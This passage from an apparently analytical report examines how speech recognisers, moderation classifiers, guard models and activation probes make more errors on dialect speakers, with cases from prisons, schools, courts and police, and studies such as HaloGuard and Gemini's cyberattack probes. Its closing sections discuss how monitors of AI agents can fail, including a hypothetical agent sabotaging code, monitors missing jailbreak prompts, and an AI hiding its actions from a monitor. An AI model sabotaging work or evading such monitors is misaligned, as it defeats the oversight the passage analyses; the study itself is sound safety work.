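All these effects were small relative to the spread of the scores, and further training could reverse the preference. One reward model from the research institute Ai2, built on a basic version of LLaMA 8B, favoured SAE by 0.41, while another, built on the version trained to follow instructions, favoured AAE by 0.19.

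Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that occurred only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". So the reward models did not penalise dialect words as such, even where they penalised whole problems in AAE. The 0.55 is hard to interpret, because the two lists do not match in meaning and "regardless" is a poor answer to the question in any dialect. But a developer who tested a reward model on a list of dialect words could miss a prejudice against whole sentences in AAE.

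In another of Yang's tests, a simple classifier learned to tell from a model's internal state, at the point where the model gave its answer, whether the problem had been in AAE or SAE. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all nine models, and between 86% and 99.6% of the time when the models read character by character.

This accuracy is less surprising than it looks, since the two versions differ in spelling and grammar throughout and a classifier could probably tell them apart from the words alone. The more useful finding is that the model's internal states still encode dialect when it answers, after the information is no longer needed to solve the problem. This doesn't show that the model uses dialect to choose its answer, but an activation probe trained to detect harm from the same internal states could use dialect as a shortcut if dialect and harm were correlated in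 its training data.

The accuracy scores give some evidence that dialect does more than add noise. Writing the problems in AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while typing errors, odd capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show which stage of training causes the drop, or whether more AAE in the training text would remove it.

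## Thresholds, human reviewers and monitors in use

A change in a monitor's score affects someone only when it produces an alert and somebody acts on it. How many of those alerts are wrong depends on the model, the threshold and how rare real harm is. A person usually checks each alert as a safeguard, but people misunderstand dialect too, and a wrong transcript can change what they hear.

### From scores to alerts

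Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 messages in a standard variety and 100,000 in a dialect. In each group, 1% of the messages are harmful, and the monitor misses 20% of those. Its false positive rate is 2% for the standard variety and 4% for the dialect.

| | Standard variety | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,980 of 99,000 | 3,960 of 99,000 |
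| All alerts | 2,780 | 4,760 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 28.8% | 16.8% |

Most alerts are wrong in both groups, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. But an alert about a standard speaker is correct more than a quarter of the time, and an alert about a dialect speaker only about one time in six. If h is the share of messages that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

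share of alerts that are correct = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

A low share of correct alerts does not prove that a monitor treats a dialect worse. If the false positive rate were 2% for both groups but only 0.5% of the dialect messages were harmful, the monitor would raise 400 correct and 1,990 false alerts about dialect speakers. The share of correct alerts would be 16.7%, almost the same as in the table. To tell whether a low share comes from a higher false positive rate or a lower rate of harmful messages, the operator has to know how many messages each group sent, which means sorting the unflagged messages by dialect as well as the flagged ones.

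The gap between dialect and standard speakers grows if the operator acts only on repeated alerts. Suppose each person sends 50 harmless messages and a third alert triggers an investigation. If errors fall at random, about 8% of standard speakers and 32% of dialect speakers will reach three false alerts. Doubling the error rate per message here roughly quadruples the share of people investigated. Real errors probably cluster on the people whose dialect is strongest, who would then reach the limit sooner.

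### Separate thresholds

Changing the threshold for everyone may not close the gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets that a statistical model rated very likely AAE and 10,000 that it rated very likely SAE. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, and the classifier flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which is unlikely, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content.

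An operator could set a higher threshold for the dialect instead. If dialect added the same amount to every score, this would remove the gap with no downside. NSFW-T's scores shifted by a nearly constant amount in AAE. In Chicano English, they separated harmful from harmless prompts less well, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

The invented monitor has the second kind of problem because it flags twice as many harmless dialect messages without catching any more harmful ones. The table shows the effects of different thresholds, assuming that scores for harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of the same width.

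| Policy | False positives, standard | False positives, dialect | Misses, standard | Misses, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Higher threshold for dialect | 2% | 2% | 20% | 29.5% |
| Lower threshold for standard | 4% | 4% | 12.6% | 20% |

Raising the threshold for dialect prevents alerts on 1,980 people's harmless messages but lets 95 more harmful ones through. That trade-off may be acceptable if the monitor detects swearing but unacceptable if it detects suicide threats. If dialect speakers mostly write to one another, they also suffer most of the harm from missed threats. Lowering the threshold for standard speakers also equalises the false positive rate, but it doesn't help dialect speakers.

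Separate thresholds also require the monitor to identify the dialect. In one test, the classifier that Google's researchers used to find AAE speech missed most of it, so many speakers would get the wrong threshold. People mix dialects within a conversation, and someone who wanted to avoid detection could imitate the dialect with the more lenient threshold. In the United States, a prison or school that set thresholds by dialect, which is closely tied to race, could expect a legal challenge.

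### What a reviewer can correct

If reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alerts in both groups, 198 remain about standard speakers and 396 about dialect speakers. Review then removes most of the harm but leaves the ratio at two to one. If reviewers understand the dialect less well and dismiss only 80% of the false alerts about its speakers, 792 of those remain and the ratio doubles to four to one. In both cases, the 200 harmful messages that the monitor missed in each group never reach a reviewer.

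Some of the best evidence on how well people understand AAE in a job that depends on it comes from *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested court reporters in Philadelphia. Certifying organisations require court reporters to be 95% or 98% accurate but do not test them on non-standard dialects.

Jones and Kalbfeld describe the procedure in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*. Nine AAE speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The researchers played the sentences to 27 working court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool. Each sentence played twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. The reporters wrote down what they heard, then paraphrased it in "classroom English". They said the recordings were clearer than what they usually heard in court.

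Court reporters got 82.9% of the words right on average, with individual scores ranging from 58.4% to 91.2%, according to Accurso in *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony*. They transcribed 59.5% of the sentences without an error. In 701 of the 2,241 transcriptions (31%), errors changed details such as who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. Only 33% of the paraphrases were correct.

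Several of the court reporters' errors involve grammar that speech recognisers also handle badly. "He a delivery man", which has a null copula, became "he's Larry, man". "He don't be in that neighborhood" means that he isn't usually there, but one reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". In "That cop partner been got transferred", the stress on "been" means that the transfer happened well in the past. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019), a reporter took "been" for a man's name and wrote "Ben".

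Jones and colleagues compared the reporters with their 95% certification standard, not with the reporters' own transcripts of SAE, so the 12-point shortfall doesn't measure a dialect gap. The sentences were also isolated and chosen for their dialect features, whereas witnesses give more context but speak in noisier rooms. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, did compare the two varieties, using private transcription services. Human and AI transcribers both made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed the meaning in ways that mattered legally.

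For someone who reviews alerts, the 33% for paraphrasing is more worrying than the 82.9% for transcription, because a reviewer has to understand what a speaker meant. Paraphrasing is not part of a court reporter's job, so the 33% may be an unfair measure of them. But accuracy in transcribing was not strongly linked to accuracy in paraphrasing, and some reporters wrote every word correctly and still paraphrased the sentence wrongly, so correcting the transcript would not be enough to ensure that a reviewer understands it.

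A judge made an error of this kind in a 2007 dissent about a 911 call in which the caller said "he finna shoot me". The judge argued that the sentence might refer to the past, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Jones and Kalbfeld point out that it cannot, because AAE speakers can leave out "is" but not "was". The sentence means "he is about to shoot me". A reviewer who made the same mistake could treat an immediate threat as a past event.

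Choosing Black reviewers would not necessarily solve this. The Black court reporters, about a quarter of the group, paraphrased better than their colleagues but did not transcribe more accurately. Jones and Kalbfeld say these reporters often made a point of explaining that they don't speak that way. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the dialect.

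Even careful transcribers disagree about how to write AAE down. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE interviews. Any two differed in 10% to 20% of their words. Many differences were stylistic, such as whether to write down every "um", but others involved AAE grammar. One company's style guide required transcribers to follow English grammar conventions and also to preserve what the speaker said. These instructions conflict when a speaker says "he be working", because writing "he's working" instead changes the meaning from a habitual action to one happening now.

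### Reading a transcript before listening

A reviewer who doubts an alert can replay the recording, but will usually have seen the transcript first. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) tested how much a suggested wording changes what people hear, using an emergency call from New Zealand in which a young man, David Bain, reported finding his family dead. Years later, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides of the case agreed that he was wrong. The court excluded the passage from Bain's retrial, and the jury acquitted him.

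Fifty students listened to the passage three times. On the first hearing, without any suggestion, nobody heard "I shot the prick". Before the second, the researchers told half the students that some people heard that phrase, and the other half that some people heard "I can't breathe". Before the third, they swapped the suggestions between the two groups.

About half of each group accepted "I shot the prick" once they had read it. Of those who accepted it, nearly all who had seen it before the alternative were confident that they heard it, and all but one of them changed their minds when the researchers suggested the alternative. Seeing the wrong phrase first also made a more plausible one harder to hear. Of the students who saw "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already seen "I shot the prick".

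The students had to interpret breathing that may have contained no words, so the effect should be weaker on clear speech. The experiment did not involve dialect, but an unfamiliar dialect can also leave listeners unsure of the words, and they may then accept the recogniser's transcript. A reviewer's confidence after checking the recording would therefore be poor evidence that the transcript is right.

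Forensic experts try to avoid this by writing several drafts before they receive any information about the case. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington's submission to a House of Lords committee, describes a recording in which police believed the speakers were discussing drug weights. An expert found that the speakers were talking about how much they could lift in the gym.

Such care is slow, because an expert can take 60 to 100 times the length of an indistinct recording to work through it. Ten seconds would take 10 to 17 minutes. If the alerts in the invented example came from ten-second passages of speech, checking all 7,540 this way would take more than 1,250 hours. Asking reviewers to write down what they hear before they see the transcript would take much less time and might prevent some of the errors.

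### Prison calls

Speech monitors combine these problems most clearly in prisons and jails in the United States. Verus, made by the Texas company LEO Technologies, is an add-on to the phone systems that prisoners use. The phone system records calls, and Amazon's speech recognition software turns them into text. Verus flags calls that contain words staff have chosen, and investigators decide whether to write a report.

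Search terms can be broad. *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm* (Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski) reports that officials in Suffolk County, New York, sometimes searched for "mara", a Spanish word that can mean a gang or just a group of friends. The county scanned more than 2.5 million calls between April 2019 and May 2020 and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. Those figures don't include how many alerts there were or how many were wrong, so they can't be used to calculate the false positive rate or the share of alerts that were correct.

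LEO Technologies has defended Verus as objective because it "focuses only on the actual words transcribed" and not on the caller's identity. The company also said Verus cannot search by legally protected groups. But transcripts contain errors, and recognisers make more of them on AAE and many accents. Amazon's recogniser had a large racial gap in the 2020 study and a small one in the later Pacific Northwest study, so the gap on today's prison calls could be large or small.

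Transcription errors can make a word search return false matches or miss words that were spoken. Harrington describes a commercial recogniser that turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage" in a phone recording from a noisy pub, which a search for "drug" would match. In a British study of young men with regional accents, a recogniser got "Bradford" wrong 4 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 5 times out of 13, so a search for those names would have missed those mentions.

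Even a perfect transcript would not make the search neutral. If investigators look for slang that one group uses more than others, they will flag that group's calls more often without searching by race. Whether the flagged calls are about crime or ordinary conversation depends on the words they pick.

Use of these systems is growing. In May 2026, LEO Technologies announced a five-year, $106 million contract with the Federal Bureau of Prisons to transcribe, translate, search and analyse prisoners' communications, according to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse*. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* reports that the large prison phone companies have made AI monitoring a default part of their services. Ohio's 2025 budget included $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's calls.

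The company's description of Verus as a tool that looks only at words is also out of date for its newer products. In July 2026, it began selling Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by voice to catch prisoners who use someone else's PIN. The company says that qualified staff must review each finding before anyone acts on it, but such a review may not achieve much. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* reports that in 2019, reporters watched a Texas sergeant check calls flagged by a similar product from another company, Securus. The sergeant sent the recordings to prosecutors even though the product rated its own matches at between 45% and 83%.

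Securus is also building a monitor that does more than search for words. Since 2023, it has used its recordings of prisoners' calls to develop a model that detects talk of possible crimes in live calls, according to Prison Legal News' *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* (2025). Training on prison calls could help, because they should include more of the dialects found in the calls it will monitor than audiobooks do. But if the calls labelled as criminal came mostly from people investigators already suspected, the model could learn to associate their way of speaking with crime.

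Neither company appears to have published error rates by dialect for its call monitoring. The laboratory studies make a gap plausible, but they do not measure how often Verus or the Securus model wrongly flags a call from an AAE speaker.

### Police recordings

Police forces use speech recognition to transcribe body-camera footage and interviews, and researchers have published more about its errors. Wang, Cusick and colleagues (2024) tested 12 recognisers in *FairLENS* on more than 300 hours of speech from over 2,300 native English speakers. Most of the team work at Axon, which makes the body cameras they used. Participants read scripts based on police work, such as a victim describing an assault, and some described an accident in their own words.

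The recognisers did worse on African American, Asian and teenage speakers and on people with Southern accents, and these groups were much the same across systems. Pairs of speakers also recorded dialogues on body cameras, indoors and outdoors. Noise made every recogniser less accurate, and accuracy fell most for some groups, including pairs of teenagers and pairs of Southern, Asian or Hispanic speakers. A recogniser that passes a fairness test in a quiet office could therefore fail the same test on a street.

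To compare systems, Wang and colleagues calculated each system's disparity, the average distance between each group's word error rate (WER) and the system's overall rate. A system with an overall rate of 15% and rates of 10% and 20% for two groups has a disparity of 5 points. A system with a rate of 30% for everyone would have a disparity of zero, so the researchers also looked at accuracy.

*FairLENS* is closer to police work than the interview studies are, but its recordings were simulations. Most participants read a script, so the test mainly measures differences in pronunciation and voice. A participant reading the script who would normally say "he walking" had to use the scripted wording. The groups are also defined by race, age and region, which are only rough guides to dialect.

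Research on forensic transcripts gives a better idea of what the errors look like. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room. A version of Whisper made 1,341 errors, equal to about 10% of the transcripts. In 59% of the errors, it replaced what the speaker said with something else.

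The researchers judged each replacement by whether it kept the meaning, made sense in context and sounded like the original. They found that 88.5% lost the meaning. In 26.5%, or about 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech (three a minute), the new words made sense and sounded similar but were wrong, which makes them hard for a reviewer to notice. In one case, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

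The recogniser also rarely signalled uncertainty. It supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, and left unmarked gaps for the other 12. A reviewer would therefore see a transcript that looked complete even where nobody could tell what the speaker had said.

Reviewers did not reliably catch transcription errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. The researchers, who are trained in phonetics, also missed errors in their early rounds of checking. They had begun with the machine's transcript, as most reviewers do.

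The study has no comparison group of standard speakers, so the 10% error rate does not measure a gap between dialect and standard speakers. An earlier study by Harrington found that recognisers made more errors on West Yorkshire speakers than on speakers of standard southern British English. *FairLENS* reports error rates by race and accent, but for transcripts of simulated speech. Neither study shows how often a police monitor raises a false alert on a dialect speaker.

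### School accounts

Schools mostly monitor what students type, so transcription errors are less of a concern, but a text classifier can still treat dialect as a sign of harm. Gaggle is software that scans students' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm and alerts school officials. Through a public records request, the Associated Press found that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms, more than 200 of which came from homework.

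Just over a third of the alerts were therefore correct, by the officials' own judgement. This is the same kind of figure as the 28.8% and 16.8% in the invented example, with the same limits. It does not give a false positive rate without the number of messages Gaggle scanned, and nobody counted the warning signs the software missed. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts, which could also have increased the misses.

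Review by school staff does not always protect a student. In 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends, and she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so officials had little discretion to treat an alert as a misunderstanding.

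The Lawrence count is not broken down by dialect. Lurye reports that companies don't disclose their false alert rates, so the public learns them only when a school district keeps its own records. Lawrence could compare the share of alerts that were false for students who write in different dialects, but officials who misread a dialect would also misjudge which of those alerts were false.

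## What this implies for tools that oversee AI systems

AI developers also run monitors over their own products. Some score what users type, and others score what a model writes or does, such as the commands an AI agent runs on a computer. The dialect evidence applies almost directly to monitors that score users' own words, but only by analogy to those that score AI output.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model whose developers have trained it to output a verdict instead of a reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, describes a common design. The guard receives a user's prompt x, estimates the probability of each of 75 labels and outputs the most likely one:

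verdict = the label ℓ with the highest P(ℓ | x)

Each label combines "safe" or "unsafe" with a subject, such as fraud or weapons. The developers set a separate threshold for each label, so the most dangerous subjects can trigger an alert at a lower probability than subjects people usually ask about for good reasons.

The input x is the prompt as the user typed it, including any dialect. The formula doesn't separate what a person wants from how they phrase it, so the guard has to learn from its training examples which differences in wording matter.

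Some newer guards also take the operator's written rules as input. *SingGuard* (2026), from a laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard that checks a message against each rule in turn, then outputs a verdict and the rule the message breaks. A message that is acceptable under one set of rules can be unacceptable under another, which is a form of concept shift. To prepare the guard for this, the researchers trained it on the same content under different rules, with the correct label for each. In tests on changed rules, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so an operator who rewrites the rules still can't be sure that the guard will follow them.

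### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. An activation probe scores these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, averages the states of all n tokens:

h = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

It then multiplies each number in the average by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w · h + b

The standard formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a value p between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert if p exceeds the threshold. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate harmful from harmless examples.

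Suppose that writing a message in a dialect instead of the standard variety changes its average state by a fixed amount d. The new score is

w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

so the score changes by w · d, whatever the message says. A real state has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the effect. Let w be (2, −1, 1), let b be −1.5, and let the dialect add (0.5, −0.1, 0.1) to the state of a harmless message.

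| Version | Average state | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Dialect | (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.4 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the dialect version. The same happens with every harmless message whose standard version has a p between 0.23 and 0.5, because the dialect always adds 1.2 to the score. It also adds 1.2 to the scores of harmful messages, so the probe misses fewer of those written in dialect. The effect is the same as lowering the threshold for dialect speakers from 0.5 to 0.23.

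If w · d were negative, the probe would miss more harmful messages in the dialect, and if it were zero, the dialect would make no difference. A model's internal states can therefore encode dialect almost perfectly, as Yang found, without the dialect affecting a probe's decisions, provided the weights that detect harm don't also respond to the dialect.

The training data largely determine how a monitor with weights w responds to a dialect direction d. Common training methods start with all weights at zero and build w from the states of the training examples, so a direction that appears in none of those states gets no weight. A dialect's direction is unlikely to be completely absent, because dialects share slang, informal spelling and casual phrasing with other text. If casual prompts were more often harmful in the training data, w · d will probably be positive.

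A fixed d is a simplification, because a dialect can shift the scores of some messages more than others, as Chicano English did with the image-prompt filter NSFW-T.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in its public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads internal states that Gemini computes anyway, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

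The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then measured errors on nine test sets that differed from the training data in length, source or format. The table compares a linear probe that averages states, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify the prompts.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
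|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
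| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreak prompts | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreak prompts | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed worst on very long prompts. The selected probe largely solved this by scoring every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest score. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, with a miss rate of 1.3%, but was 22 times as expensive.

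Some differences in the table are based on very little data. The false positive rates for conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which implies a set of 61 conversations. The averaging probe flagged five of them, the selected probe seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve.

Kramár and colleagues do not describe any of the nine test sets as varying in dialect or language. The ordinary prompts include real user traffic, which may vary in both, but the paper gives no separate results for that variation. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts overall, and it could have done so while flagging 20% of the harmless messages in a dialect that made up 2% of those prompts.

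A better way of combining token scores can help a probe handle long prompts, because length mainly affects how those scores should be combined, but it probably would not work for dialect. Dialect changes the internal states the probe reads, so the probe has to learn from examples that this change is harmless. Such examples should be much easier to add than prompts of 900,000 tokens.

Using the highest-scoring stretch could make dialect errors more common. Suppose only a quarter of the harmless message in the earlier example is in dialect. An averaging probe adds a quarter of 1.2 to the score, which gives a p of 0.38 and no alert. A probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch can add the full 1.2 if one stretch is entirely in dialect, which is enough for an alert. Kramár and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a linear probe using the highest value of a moving average flagged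 75% of the harmless conversations about security, compared with 8% for the averaging probe.

The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model decides those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Passing about 8% of cases (about 3% according to an appendix) to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

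The researchers chose to count a false alert on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily in the overall error as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alert on a harmless security question. This weighting protects most users from false alerts, but it protects a dialect group only in proportion to the group's share of the traffic used to set the threshold.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

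A probe can be highly accurate on its test data without having learned to detect harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal states of seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, but they missed between 57% and 100% of the harmful prompts from two other collections.

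To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o then rephrased the sentences without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful prompts in their training data.

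The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

These probes had an unusually easy shortcut because their harmless training prompts were mostly everyday instructions or general questions, so a phrase like "how to make a" followed by something dangerous had few harmless counterparts. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in training, and their selected probe flagged only 6.7% of new ones. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones helps a good deal.

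Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English and did not test dialect. A probe that relies on phrasing might miss a harmful request in African American English because the wording doesn't resemble the harmful training examples, or flag a harmless one because the dialect shares words with them.

An experiment with images suggests that much of a probe's accuracy can come from features that merely accompany its target. In *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), researchers trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in photographs. For each object, such as a horse, they collected photographs without horses that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing one, then trained a new probe on those photographs as though they did show horses. The new probes averaged 74% accuracy without ever being given a correct example of their object, compared with 81% for the original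 probes and 50% for guessing. Background and other associated features could therefore provide most of the original probes' advantage over guessing. Text models may differ, but a developer who reports only a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of it comes from such features.

### How non-Latin script became a warning sign

HaloGuard's developers created a shortcut of this kind while trying to make their guard work better in other languages. An early version, trained only on English, missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. The developers then translated harmful training examples into other languages but left the harmless ones in English. Every training prompt in Chinese characters was now harmful, so the characters alone predicted the label. As a result, the guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

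The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt into 46 languages besides English, together with a harmless prompt on the same subject that used much of the same vocabulary. The final collection has about 1.26 million prompts, with harmful and harmless examples in every language.

When translating, language models tended to turn slang and terse messages into polished, formal prose, which could have taught the guard to associate a tone with a label. The developers therefore made the translating model describe the tone of each message before translating it. They also used a model to check that translations of harmful prompts had kept their intent, but in a trial it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. They switched this check off for several African languages. Automatic quality checks can thus fail on the language varieties a developer most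 needs to add.

The table gives the smaller HaloGuard model's errors for each group of languages. The last column gives the share of each group's training prompts that were harmful.

| Languages | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
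| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the repair only partial and compares these rates with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from other, easier tests. On the test that produced these rates, the guard flagged harmless Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts about as often as English ones, so the repair seems to have worked for those languages. It clearly did not work for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the guard flagged about two thirds of harmless prompts. The larger model did only slightly better, at 61% and 53%.

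The high rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages may each describe a single language. The report's overall false positive rate of 23.9% matches what the group rates would produce if the test covered the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark. Its only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

The report attributes the problem to a low share of harmful training prompts in those languages. Its figures don't support this, because the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did well. Poorer translations or the underlying model's weaker command of Hindi and Thai could be responsible, but the developers did not test either explanation. Balancing the labels within each language evidently removes one shortcut but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The same may be true of adding balanced examples in AAE.

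### Differences between real users

The prompts a chatbot receives vary a great deal between users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares prompts from different times, groups of users and places in WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between the public and OpenAI's models. The comparisons use MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1.

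They also trained small chat models on prompts from one time, group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether their replies were better than those a second model, trained on prompts from the same setting as the test, gave to the same questions.

| Difference between prompts | Average MAUVE similarity | Replies judged worse | Replies judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples, for comparison | 0.96 | – | – |
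| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Place produced by far the largest difference in the prompts, and some of that difference may come from language. The researchers meant to include only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. They also read a sample of the prompts and found cultural differences and possible signs of English as a second language.

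The size of the shift does not predict the loss of quality well. Prompts from different groups of users were more alike than prompts from different times, yet the shift between groups reduced the quality of replies much more. This is partly due to the study's design, because in the comparisons over time the two competing models shared much of their training data, which would make their replies more similar.

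These were chat models, and a monitor might lose much less accuracy because its task is simpler than writing a good reply. The comparison of the prompts is more relevant to monitors. A monitor tested on prompts from California would receive very different ones in Paris, even with the same chatbot and threshold.

### Monitors of users' messages

The findings of the dialect studies likely extend to monitors that score what users type. The OpenAI Moderation API and the image-prompt filters that Kim and colleagues tested already do this, and their errors changed when the same requests were in another dialect. A guard in front of a chatbot takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of verdict. HaloGuard's trouble with script shows that a recent guard built on a general language model can learn to treat the form of a message as a sign of harm.

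The evidence does not show the size or even the direction of the effect in a particular product, since NSFW-T became stricter on text in AAE and the Moderation API became slightly more lenient. People writing in their own dialect may also use fewer dialect features than that study's prompts, which a language model wrote. A chatbot's guard can also often use the earlier conversation as context.

A developer can't assume that a guard will be too strict with dialect speakers, or that it will be too lenient. If it is too strict, it would refuse ordinary questions about medicines or the law more often when they are asked in African American English (AAE). If it is too lenient, it would more often let through dangerous requests in AAE, or fail to respond to a message from someone in danger.

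### Monitors of an AI's own output and actions

A monitor that checks an AI agent scores the agent's text and records of its actions. The narrow population here is the set of models and tasks that supplied the monitor's training examples. A new model may write shorter explanations, use different software tools or work in a field the monitor has never covered. Like dialect, these differences can change the input without changing whether the behaviour is harmful.

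Developers could easily repeat HaloGuard's mistake when building monitors for AI agents. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of a coding agent doing its job properly and almost none of an agent sabotaging its work. The developer stages 500 cases of sabotage in a test environment whose folders all have the prefix "demo". The prefix appears in every harmful record and no harmless one, so a monitor can reach perfect accuracy on similar data by detecting the prefix. In real use, it would miss sabotage in folders without the prefix and flag honest work in folders with it. As with HaloGuard, the developer should also record the agent behaving properly in the test environment.

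The analogy with dialect gives reason to expect that a monitor's errors will change when the AI model or task does, but the size of the dialect gaps does not predict the size of that change. Some dialect gaps come from people's prejudices, which entered the labels and text that language models learned from. People have no comparable history of looking down on a particular AI model's writing style. A developer can also generate thousands of records from a new model before releasing it, while someone auditing a monitor for dialect needs to find speakers. A gap between AI models should therefore be easier to detect, if the developer looks for it.

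A monitor's success on dialect is also less reassuring because dialect speakers are not trying to avoid detection. A monitor that handles unfamiliar but honest writing could still fail if an AI system were trying to hide what it was doing, and no dialect study addresses that.

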